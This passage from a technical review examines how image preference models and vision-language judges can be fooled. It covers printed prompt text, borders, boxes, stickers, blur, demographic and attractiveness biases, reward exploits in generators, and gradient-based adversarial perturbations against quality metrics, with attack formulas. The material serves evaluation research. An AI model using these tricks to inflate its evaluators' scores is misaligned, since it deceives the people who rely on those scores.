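| Hue | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.004 |
| Blur | −0.44 | +0.35 | −0.16 | +0.013 |

Each figure is the change in score at the strong end of the edit. Both the LAION predictor and PickScore gave photographs lower scores after their lightness was changed. Xu calls this a preference for fidelity. The scorers never received the original for comparison, so the edited versions must have looked less like the kind of picture that scores well. The lightness row combines lightening and darkening, so it doesn't show whether brighter photographs score higher.

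*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which trained models to fill in missing parts of pictures, offers weaker evidence about brightness. Training with PickScore led to dim light, muted colors and few details, unlike training with HPSv2. Many properties change at once during training, so these results can't isolate the effect of brightness.

### Blur, contrast, sharpening and noise

Blurring photographs of faces lowered their scores from the LAION predictor and ImageReward but raised their PickScore by 0.35. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gain corresponds to a prediction that about 59% of people would choose the blurred photograph over the sharp one. Xu describes this as a mild sign of reward hacking. "Exploit" is the better word because no generator was involved, but even that assumes viewers would not prefer the blurred version. Soft focus can flatter a face, and landscapes or street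 scenes might give a different result.

Xu treats HPSv2's reactions as negligible because the numbers are small, but HPSv2's raw scores are also small, typically near 0.3. Benchmarks usually multiply them by 100, as in the astronaut picture's score of 31.45. If Xu's figures are raw scores, as their size suggests, the gain from blur is about 1.3 points on the benchmark scale. That would be more than the 1.15 points the astronaut picture gained between guidance scales of 5.5 and 20. HPSv2 may therefore favor blur at least as strongly as PickScore does.

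Preference models appear not to have been tested directly on changes in contrast, sharpening or added noise. A later section covers tests of sharpening and contrast on video quality metrics, but those metrics are trained on different data and applied to different images. The closest test on vision-language judges uses gamma correction, which changes contrast by shifting the midtones. A small experiment could fill the gap by applying each edit at five or six strengths to a few hundred generated images and asking people to rate the results.

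Some visible damage does lower scores. Xu squeezed or widened the torsos in 54 generated pictures by up to 20%. The LAION predictor's scores fell by 0.11, PickScore's by 0.08 and ImageReward's by 0.04, and scores fell further as the distortion grew (a correlation of −0.40). A gain elsewhere could easily outweigh drops this small. The blur edit raised PickScore's scores by more than four times as much as the torso edit lowered them.

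### Words inside the picture

Text in an image can change how a model interprets the rest of it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. They called this a typographic attack. Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, so CLIP benefited from learning to read those words. Someone could therefore try to raise a picture's CLIPScore by printing the prompt on it.

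*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of such tricks, tested vision-language judges on a benchmark called FRAME. It has 500 generated images, 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. The researchers needed images that matched their prompts to varying degrees, because a judge can't raise the rating of a picture that already has the top score. GPT-4o wrote an instruction from a list of elements, such as three flamingos drinking from a watering hole in a meadow. The researchers then swapped some elements, perhaps asking for four flamingos in a rainforest, and had DALL·E 3 draw the altered version. People rated how well each picture matched the original instruction from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.57.

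Eight judges then scored every picture from 0 to 5, before and after a set of manipulations. Four judges came from OpenAI (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their "mini" versions), three from the open LLaVA family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows the lowest and highest change in average score across the five kinds of picture for three of the judges.

| Manipulation | Versions tried | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
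|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 16 | −0.1% to +6.4% | −2.2% to +13.7% | +0.4% to +15.8% |
| Gamma correction | 16 | −0.9% to +7.3% | +0.1% to +15.4% | +0.8% to +9.8% |
| Black border | 7 | +1.6% to +11.1% | −6.1% to +13.7% | +1.2% to +20.9% |
| The words "Reference Image" | 5 | −1.7% to +6.0% | −7.6% to −0.4% | +7.4% to +36.6% |
| One keyword from the instruction | 5 | +0.3% to +6.4% | −1.2% to +9.7% | +4.9% to +29.9% |
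| The whole instruction | 5 | +4.0% to +7.0% | +7.5% to +44.1% | +39.1% to +109.6% |
| Boxes drawn around objects | 1 | −1.5% to +18.0% | +5.7% to +80.2% | −5.8% to +28.4% |
| Beauty filter (people only) | 1 | −0.6% | −8.3% | +3.8% |

Printing the whole instruction on the picture worked best, raising the average score in all 40 combinations of judge and picture type. The percentages exaggerate some effects because the starting scores were low. The largest increase, 109.6%, is LLaVA-1.5-13B's rise from 0.83 to 1.74 on animals, while GPT-4.1's 4.0% increase on outdoor scenes is a rise from 2.81 to 2.92. Boxes had a large effect on GPT-4o, whose average for indoor scenes rose from 1.14 to 2.05, but they mostly lowered Qwen's scores.

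Hwang and colleagues tried several versions of most manipulations and reported the most effective one for each judge and picture type. Even if an edit had no real effect, the highest of 16 independent random results would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of five about 1.2. The smaller gains for brightness, gamma and borders are therefore too high by an unknown amount. This problem doesn't affect the boxes, which had only one version, and choosing the best of five text positions is not enough to explain a doubled score.

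Larger models were not clearly more resistant to manipulation. GPT-4o's average score rose in 23 of 34 combinations of manipulation and picture type, and GPT-4o-mini's rose in 22. The beauty filter raised scores for four of the eight judges and lowered them for the other four.

Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the manipulations affect direct comparisons. They generated a second picture for every instruction, had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the two, and showed each pair in both orders to cancel position preference. In four of the five picture types, the first set won no more often than the second. After they printed the instructions on the first set, it won more often in all four. Combining two manipulations raised scores slightly more than using one. For indoor scenes, GPT-4.1-mini's scores rose by 22.9% with the best pair and 17.1% with the best single manipulation.

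Two revisions to the judge's prompt failed to fix the problem. One told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore superficial or stylistic changes that did not affect how well the picture matched the instruction. The other asked it to reason step by step before scoring.

| Manipulation | Standard prompt | Warned about superficial changes | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +5.9% | +6.2% | +5.7% |
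| Black border | +10.4% | +10.1% | +7.4% |
| The whole instruction | +5.8% | +5.3% | +6.0% |
| Boxes drawn around objects | −1.0% | +1.4% | +4.1% |

The warning had almost no effect. Step-by-step reasoning weakened the effect of borders but made boxes more effective, perhaps because the boxes drew the judge's reasoning to the objects. Hwang and colleagues chose the versions under the standard prompt and reused them under the other two, so the later runs are a partly fresh test of whether the gains came from luck in choosing versions. The gains barely shrank, so luck can't explain most of them.

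Some of the gains may have been deserved. The judges' instructions covered quality as well as relevance, and brightening a dark picture can improve it. Hwang and colleagues collected human ratings only for the original images. Gains from printed text are much more clearly undeserved, because writing "three black pianos" across a picture of a theater with two pianos still leaves the picture one piano short.

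The judges in the FRAME study date from 2025 or earlier. Huang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that printed text tended to count against a picture in direct comparisons. The two results can both be right because judges of image editing and text-to-image output have different tasks. When a judge rates how well an edit preserved the source picture, added words look like an unrequested change. A text-to-image judge has only the prompt to compare the picture with, so words that repeat the prompt look like a match.

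### Watermarks, logos and stickers

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) showed that many photographs labeled "carton" in the ImageNet dataset carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of cartons. Adding a similar watermark to other pictures made a wide range of models more likely to label them as cartons. A quality scorer could learn the same kind of shortcut, but its direction is hard to guess. Watermarks might raise the score because they often appear on professional stock photographs, or lower it because they obscure part of the picture.

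There is little direct evidence on scorers. Among the newer judges that Huang and colleagues tested, a watermark had little effect on direct comparisons, but it changed some numerical ratings by more than noise would. Qwen 3.5's quality rating changed by an average of 0.69 points, compared with a noise level of 0.35. That average is of the size of the changes, not their direction, so it doesn't show whether the watermark raised or lowered the rating.

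A sticker covering at most 4% of the picture moved every judge's ratings further than any change to brightness, saturation, borders or printed text. It changed GPT-5.5's rating for preserving the rest of the picture by 1.95 points on average, and pictures with stickers tended to lose direct comparisons.

Huang and colleagues count this as an error because the sticker left the requested edit intact. Human annotators confirmed this on 30 examples of each alteration, and separate models that had passed a test on deliberately damaged edits checked more. But nobody checked whether the alterations made the picture worse, so a judge that lowers its score because of a stray sticker may be right.

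### How much of this concerns preference models

Very little of the controlled evidence covers preference models. Most of what exists comes from 20 photographs with altered saturation, scored by two models, and Xu's edits to faces and bodies, scored by three. The next section covers Mannering and colleagues' edits to the attractiveness of faces. None of the experiments with printed text, borders, boxes, watermarks or stickers tested PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, MPS or HPSv3.

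Printed text might also fool PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS. All three start from CLIP, which the handwritten label fooled, and the annotators who supplied their later training data had few chances to reject a picture with the prompt written on it. But people who saw such a picture would probably have voted against it, and garbled lettering is common enough in generated images that a scorer could have learned to treat text as a bad sign. Only a test can settle this, and it would take just an afternoon to print the prompt on existing images and score them again.

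### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

Preference models can also fail by ignoring what the user wanted. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested prompts that ask for unattractive pictures. They had a language model alter 300 ordinary captions by adding to each two to four features that annotation guides treat as faults, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Image generators then produced one picture from the original caption and one from the altered caption. Each scorer received both pictures and the altered caption, and was marked correct if it preferred the picture that a large vision-language model had judged the better match. That model agreed closely with human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

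| Scorer | Chose the better match |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

In nearly all pairs the degraded picture was the right answer, so these figures mostly measure how often a scorer chose it. CLIP and BLIP, which were not trained on human preferences, did best, which rules out the explanation that the prompts were too complicated for small models. One prompt asked for a badly lit, noisy, low-quality picture, and HPSv3 gave 11.56 to the clean version and 0.17 to the noisy one.

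The two pictures in each pair differ in many ways, including composition. A narrower test by Guo and colleagues comes closer to a single-property edit. They generated pictures expressing happiness with Google's Nano Banana, then used the same model to change the emotion to anger, fear or sadness while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture higher only 19% of the time. It scored the matching picture higher 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. The rates for anger, fear and sadness were 70%, 64% and 88% with HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% with BLIP.

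They then selected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects from the photo-contest dataset AVA. An image generator made a clean counterpart of each from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 was given the full caption, which described the effect, but still scored the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for pictures imitating degraded film and about 8 for intentional blur.

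Part of the average gap may come from comparing photographs with generated images, which can differ in polish regardless of style. About 10,000 paintings also averaged only 5.86 on HPSv3, and Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. That average would have placed the paintings tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators.

Guo and colleagues think the scorers do what their developers intended, which is to find pictures that people in general consider attractive. They object to that goal. HPSv3's data collection supports this reading. Annotators had to agree with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs with more than 95% agreement, so the training data largely excluded pictures that divide people.

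The argument holds if HPSv3 is used to measure general appeal. But its annotators also had to consider prompt fit, and developers use its scores to rank generators on how well they follow prompts. For that use, preferring a cheerful face when the prompt describes an angry one is an error, and it would reward a generator for ignoring part of the prompt.

### The scoring paradox

Ba, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025) that scorers also undervalue pictures with more in them than the prompt mentions, a "scoring paradox". They had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, generated pictures from the detailed prompts and scored them against the short ones. They report that plain pictures typically scored higher than the richer ones on CLIP, PickScore and ImageReward.

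Their explanation treats the CLIP score as a ratio of amounts of information:

CLIP score ≈ shared / √(text × (shared + extra))

Here "text" is the information in the prompt, "shared" is the part of it that the picture also contains, and "extra" is everything else in the picture. If the prompt contains 4 units of information, a plain picture with 3 shared units and 1 extra unit scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A richer picture with 3.5 shared units and 8.75 extra units scores 3.5/√(4 × 12.25) = 0.50. The extra detail lowers the score even though the picture covers more of the prompt.

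The formula is an analogy, because CLIP's training doesn't force the cosine to equal this ratio. But training may push the cosine in the same direction, since a picture full of unmentioned objects could also match many other captions.

The paper's accuracy figures support only a weak version of the paradox. Ba and colleagues compared pictures made from detailed prompts with pictures that users had preferred in Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore. CLIP scored the richer picture higher in 53% of pairs and ImageReward in 58%, both close to chance. HPSv2 did so in 72% and PickScore in 75%. Training on human preferences seems to remove much of the problem for these two, at least on these pictures.

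The comparison has two further weaknesses. The richer pictures came from newer generators, whose better quality could mask a penalty for extra detail. The paper also always ranks the richer picture first, without asking people about each pair. Its own scorer reaches 100% on this test, but it could do so by learning to recognize the newer generators' style. An experimenter could learn more from a controlled edit, by adding one object at a time to a finished picture, keeping the prompt unchanged, and checking whether scores fall while human ratings stay the same.

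### From an edit to an exploit

Editing a single image can show what causes its score to change. If PickScore rises after a blur, the blur caused the rise, because nothing else changed. That result applies only to the edit strength and kind of picture tested. Xu found that the same lightness edit could shift the LAION predictor's scores in one direction on generated faces and slightly in the opposite direction on photographs.

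A controlled edit can't show whether a generator trained on the score would learn to use the exploit. Printed text doubled some of LLaVA's scores, but a generator that can't spell might never produce a legible prompt for training to reinforce. High saturation is much easier to reach, since one setting raises it. Training may also produce combinations of changes that nobody thought to test. The effective edits are therefore only candidates, and finding out which ones a generator adopts requires training one on the score and examining its images.

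## Controlled edits and user studies of faces

Researchers have tested scorers more thoroughly on faces than on most other subjects. The attractive and unattractive faces in the opening example come from Mannering and colleagues, who asked whether an attractive face raises a picture's rating. They tested this first with people, then with scorers, and finally with generators guided by those scorers.

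### What people prefer

Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people online and kept the 47 who finished the survey and did not withdraw consent. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Two faces in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and two came from a generator trained on that collection. The researchers told participants that all four were AI-generated and revealed the deception afterwards. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

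A misshapen eye in a generated face makes the face less attractive and the picture worse, so attractive faces could rank higher simply because they have fewer defects. Mannering and colleagues therefore compared only the two photographs in each set. These have no generation defects, and CelebA-HQ labels none of them as blurry. This largely rules out fidelity as the explanation, but good lighting can still improve both a photograph and the looks of the person in it.

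Participants favored attractive faces even when the question was about fidelity. For each set, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one. They averaged these differences for each participant, because one person's 20 rankings are not independent. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether such differences tend to be above zero, gave p = 0.0018 for the fidelity wording and p = 0.0006 for the aesthetic wording. The preference was stronger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028 on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two separate groups), but this result is less certain because there were so few participants. Trustworthy-looking faces also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiar faces did not, which counts against the idea that participants were rewarding celebrities they recognized.

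Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have raised their ratings of faces they had already put first. An earlier experiment, *Too beautiful to be fake* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by having 150 people rate 109 photographs of real faces before telling them that some were AI-generated. Participants were less likely to call the attractive faces fake. PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* adds that the trend was simple for men, while for women both very attractive and very unattractive faces tended to pass as real. If beauty makes a face seem more real, it could also raise the face's fidelity ranking.

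### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used the same rankings to simulate a leaderboard. From each set they took a photograph that participants had rated less attractive and a generated face rated more attractive, and let the participants' rankings decide the winner. Both sides started at 1,500 Elo points. Over 10,000 runs with the matches in random order, the generated faces finished at 1,562 on average and the photographs at 1,438, a 124-point lead that corresponds to winning about 67% of matches. When they instead paired more attractive photographs with less attractive generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points.

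The generated faces were 33.8 points more attractive in the first pairing, while the photographs were only 9.8 points more attractive in the second. A straight line through the two results puts the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness, so attractiveness probably accounts for most of the 124-point lead. The estimate also suggests that participants saw little difference in fidelity between photographs and generated faces, in which case attractiveness did not have to outweigh a large difference in quality.

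Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as evidence of a vulnerability, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard. Real leaderboards also include other kinds of images, such as landscapes and logos. If one vote in ten involved such a pair of faces and the two generators were otherwise equal, the lead would shrink to about 12 points. Still, it is realistic to assume that a generator's faces could be more attractive than real ones. Participants in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* rated AI-generated faces as more attractive, although another study of computer-generated faces found the opposite.

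### Editing 40 attributes

CelebA-HQ labels each photograph for 40 attributes, such as "young", "wearing hat" and "attractive". Mannering and colleagues edited 100 of the photographs with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a picture, shifts the code toward one attribute and decodes the result. They applied each attribute to each photograph at four random strengths, producing 16,000 pictures. Seven scorers rated the pictures with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers correlated each scorer's ratings with the strength of the edit.

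| Scorer | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby (−0.58) |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young (0.56) |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face (0.47) |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose (0.49) |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION predictor | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 started from CLIP models, and CLIP shows no such preference, so the three scorers probably learned it from human choices. ImageReward's weaker preference fits the user study, since its annotators' instructions stressed fidelity and prompt fit over personal taste. But ImageReward also has a different base model, so the instructions may not be the reason. Detailed captions written by a language model removed ImageReward's preference and usually weakened those of the other scorers.

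"Attractive" has an advantage over the other attributes in this comparison because its direction combines everything that separates photographs labeled attractive from the rest, which may include youth, slimness and makeup. The editing model may also draw some faces better than others.

To avoid the second problem, Mannering and colleagues turned to unedited photographs. They relied mainly on HPSv3, the only one of the five preference models whose training data included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a set of faces that people had rated for beauty from 1 to 5. Attractiveness therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. They also ran a LASSO regression, which drops the weaker predictors as a penalty increases. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute,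 wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. The attribute with the largest single correlation always drops out last, so that result adds nothing new, but the size of the gap means the other attributes predict little that attractiveness does not already cover.

### Generated faces become more attractive

The next experiments used preference models to steer generators. Mannering and colleagues measured the results with an attractiveness predictor whose scores run from 0 to 1. They trained it on people's judgments of photographs, and it matches CelebA's "attractive" label 81% of the time.

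First, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. The predicted attractiveness of both models' faces rose over three passes of training. The faces also became younger and more feminine, and the face generator often turned non-White faces into White ones. Some artifacts also disappeared, which may explain part of the rise in attractiveness.

For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the researchers used ReNO, which adjusts a picture's starting noise, to raise HPSv2.1 scores over 20 steps. Across 5,000 pictures from the generator PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input and is supposed to reward pictures that fit it, so better drawing can't justify higher scores for faces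 that moved away from the prompt's description.

### Changing the question or correcting the score

Developers could try to prevent the preference when they collect choices. Asking about fidelity weakened it in the user study but did not remove it. Mannering and colleagues also suggest making annotators slow down. Participants who took longer over the survey showed less bias, though that trend was not statistically significant. ImageReward's annotators gave separate ratings before ranking.

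The other approach corrects the scores of a finished model:

adjusted score = score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

The two constants are chosen to minimize

loss = (adjusted score − score)² + λ × mutual information(attractiveness, adjusted score)

Mutual information is zero when a face's attractiveness does not help predict its score. The first term keeps the adjusted scores close to the originals. Mannering and colleagues fitted the constants on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested them on another 9,000 from each, using prompts that did not mention attractiveness. Across four preference models, the correlation between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

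Most of that success comes from using the same predictor to make the correction and measure the result. The correction could also do harm. If a misshapen eye lowers a face's predicted attractiveness, the formula restores some of the points the face lost for the defect. Checking for this would require comparing the scores before and after correction with new human judgments of quality. A generator trained on the adjusted score might also learn to exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor.

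### Optimizing the noise with a control

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO, but to test whether raising a score changes who appears in a picture and how much clothing they wear. They ran 100 steps on three fast generators with five scorers: PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and the LAION predictor.

Any optimization of the noise changes a picture somewhat, so the paper includes a control objective that measures only the amount of fine detail in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The control was not trained on any data, so it cannot have learned anyone's preferences. The main text describes it as increasing fine detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards reducing it, which would change pictures in the opposite way.

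For sexualized content, the prompts asked for full-body photographs of men and women in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. A classifier for content that is "not safe for work" (NSFW) labeled each picture before and after optimization. Raising PickScore increased the share it flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest rise for any pairing of scorer and generator was 25 points, with PickScore and PixArt-α. The researchers also measured exposed skin as

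skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothing + hair)

where each term is an area in pixels. With PickScore, this rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

For race, the prompts described people only by occupation, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators produce little variety from such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor without the prompt mentioning race or gender. The search often failed, and 1,114 of the 1,800 starting pictures showed people whom their method classified as White. They then raised each score and classified the pictures again.

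| Objective | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Female to male | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| LAION predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| Control | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

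Averaged over the three groups, the control turned 19.6% of non-White people White, so PickScore's 21.0% is not evidence of a preference for White faces. HPSv2's 89.2% and ImageReward's 76.1% are far above what optimization alone produces.

PickScore also produced changes in the other direction, turning 16.1% of White people Black, compared with 2.3% for the control. Abdel Magid and colleagues' figures imply that the overall share of White people rose from about 62% to about 95% with HPSv2 and 90% with ImageReward, but fell to about 54% with PickScore and 44% with the LAION predictor. The convergence on White faces therefore depends on the scorer. When the researchers lowered the HPSv2 score instead of raising it, the share fell to about 52%.

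The gender results partly conflict with those of Mannering and colleagues, who raised the HPSv2.1 scores of 300 portraits from PixArt-α. This changed 61 faces from male to female and only three from female to male. In the occupation pictures, raising HPSv2 scores changed slightly more women into men than men into women. The prompts may explain the difference, since a scorer may give higher scores to feminine faces in portraits but to men when the prompt names certain jobs.

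### Scoring matched faces

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested that expectation directly, without any optimization. They took three datasets of matched pictures that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, and scored every version with the same prompt. For each scorer, dataset and prompt they fitted

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

after rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of 1. Occupations produced the largest gender differences. On average, they made up 27.4 of the 30 prompt terms with the biggest gaps. Scorers tended to rate men higher for jobs that mostly men do and women higher for jobs that mostly women do, according to US employment statistics. The pattern was lopsided, because men also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while women did not score higher for majority-male ones. The differences shrank in a dataset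 whose pictures included uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because those gave the scorer better evidence of the job.

HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Their preference therefore doesn't depend on linking White faces with good qualities. VQAScore did link the two, ranking White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones.

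These rankings fit the shift toward White faces under optimization, but the matched pictures sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair and background as well as in race or gender. A generator may also draw some groups better than others. Xu's edits lowered PickScore by changing the lightness of everything except the skin, which shows that such side effects can change a score.

### Labels from classifiers

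Nearly all the evidence on generated people depends on automatic labels, and the classifiers that supply them are also biased. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three NSFW classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in everyday scenes. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), two of three classifiers made the same error with artworks.

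Comparing pictures before and after optimization removes part of this problem. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of ordinary pictures of women both before and after, the difference is unaffected. But if it reacts more strongly to bare shoulders on a woman than on a man, the same loss of clothing produces a larger rise for women. The skin measure is less prone to this error because it counts pixels, and it showed a similar gap between women and men.

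Errors in gender classification can look like real findings. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three gender classifiers on 26,400 generated faces. One of them, DeepFace, recognized only 9.7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's "unhappy" women as female. If optimization made an unhappy woman look happier, such a classifier could report a change from male to female.

Mannering and colleagues used a classifier trained on the FairFace dataset. Doh and colleagues tested a FairFace classifier and found it much more reliable, misreading about 11% of women in the worst case. At that rate, even if all 300 of Mannering and colleagues' starting faces had been women, there would be about 34 false changes, fewer than the 61 they observed. Misreading may therefore explain some of the shift, but probably not all.

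Abdel Magid and colleagues labeled race by comparing each picture's CLIP vector with the average vectors of photographs of people who had stated their own race. HPSv2 is also built on CLIP, so optimizing pictures for its score might change their CLIP vectors more than it changes their appearance. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, caused a similar shift. The surest check is to ask people to rate a few hundred of the optimized pictures, as Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, where participants rated the skin tone, age and sexual content of other generated images.

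### Taste or error

Guo and colleagues think scorers do what their developers intended, and some of the evidence on faces fits this view. PickScore gives attractive faces higher scores, which may accurately reflect its users' taste, and someone choosing a picture for an advertisement may want that information.

Among HPSv3's annotators, 89% were between 18 and 40 years old, so its scores may be a poor guide to what older people like.

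The defense fails when the question is about fidelity. A person who ranks one photograph above another for fidelity because its subject is better looking has made a mistake, and a scorer that predicts this answer perfectly has learned the mistake. Psychologists call the general tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues, such as intelligence or honesty, the attractiveness halo effect.

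Vision-language models do the same. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed seven models photographs of 462 people, with and without a beauty filter, and had them choose between descriptions such as "confident" and "insecure". The filter affected the models' answers in 86.2% of 91 scenarios on average, and in 94.8% of the relevant scenarios the models linked attractiveness with the more positive trait. These shifts are errors regardless of what viewers like, because a filter does not make anyone more confident.

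The same preference can therefore be suitable for choosing an advertisement but wrong for a leaderboard meant to rank generators by how well they draw. An accurate preference still causes problems as a training reward, because a generator trained only to maximize the score will never produce the plainer of two faces, even if 40 of 100 people prefer it.

The scorers' biases on race and sexualized content are harder to defend as taste. PickScore may accurately reflect what some anonymous users clicked, but a person who asks for a woman holding a book has not asked for her to be undressed. A prompt for a doctor fits a doctor of any race, so the racial error shows only across many pictures, when HPSv2 turns nearly everyone White.

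None of these experiments measures how large a flaw an attractive face can hide. An experimenter could add a known defect, such as a misshapen iris, to an attractive face, leave a plainer face intact, and have people and scorers pick the better-drawn picture. Repeating this with increasingly large defects would show how bad the flaw must be before they pick the plainer face.

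## Adversarial attacks on quality metrics and CLIP

Unlike a controlled edit, which the experimenter thinks of in advance, an adversarial attack uses an optimizer to choose the change pixel by pixel, solely to raise the score. The linear argument given earlier suggests that such a change can move a score hundreds of times as far as random noise of the same size, but the effect on a real scorer has to be measured. Researchers have done this for no-reference quality metrics and for CLIP.

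### What the attacker knows and may change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the scorer's weights and can compute how the score responds to every pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the scores, or prepare the attack on other models and hope it also works on the scorer.

Most attacks also limit how far each pixel value can change (the limit is written ε). Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to two levels, which people rarely notice. A tight limit partly removes the need for human raters, because if people cannot see the change, any gain in the quality score is the scorer's error.

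Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, measure an attack's success by the absolute gain. For n images and a metric f, this is

absolute gain = (1/n) × Σ (f(attacked image) − f(original image))

They first rescale each metric so that its scores for the original images run from 0 to 1. If the originals scored from 20 to 80 on a metric and an attack raised one picture from 50 to 65, the gain would be 0.25. They also convert all the metrics to the scale of one reference metric, which did not affect the ranking.

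### How attackers compute a perturbation

The simplest attack takes one step. It computes the gradient of the score and moves every pixel value by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the score:

attacked image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the score)

One large step can overshoot, so an iterated attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each and clips any pixel that goes past the limit. Against the HyperIQA metric, a single step of 10/255 lowered scores by 0.242 on average, while ten small steps within the same limit raised them by 1.210, more than the whole range of the original scores.

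A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that raises the score of almost any image it is added to. An attacker can make one by averaging the gradient steps for many training images, by adjusting a single pattern until it works across a training set, or by training a small network to produce it. This takes computing time and access to the scorer, but the attacker can then add the finished pattern to new images without further computation to find it.

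Other attacks are designed to hide the change. One multiplies the gradient by a map of local activity, which is high around edges and fine detail. The perturbation then falls mostly on textured regions such as grass or hair, where people are less likely to see it than in a clear sky. Another raises the score while keeping the mean squared difference from the original image fixed.

### Fifteen metrics under attack

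Antsiferova and colleagues ran nine attacks of these kinds on 15 no-reference metrics, 13 for images and two for video. They tested the attacks on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, 11,346 three-frame clips from the Vimeo-90k collection, and a high-definition video of a blue sky. The usual limit on the perturbation was 10/255, though two of the three universal attacks had a looser limit.

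The table shows eight of the metrics. The last two columns give the energy distance, which measures how far the whole distribution of scores shifted. A negative value means scores fell.

| Metric | Average gain, all attacks | Shift under the ten-step attack | Shift under an optimized universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 1.403 | −0.390 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.203 | −0.024 |
| RankIQA | 0.184 | 1.063 | 0.295 |
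| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.836 | 0.632 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.279 | 1.011 | 0.756 |
| SPAQ | 0.671 | 1.514 | 0.605 |
| VSFA | 0.899 | 2.054 | 1.151 |
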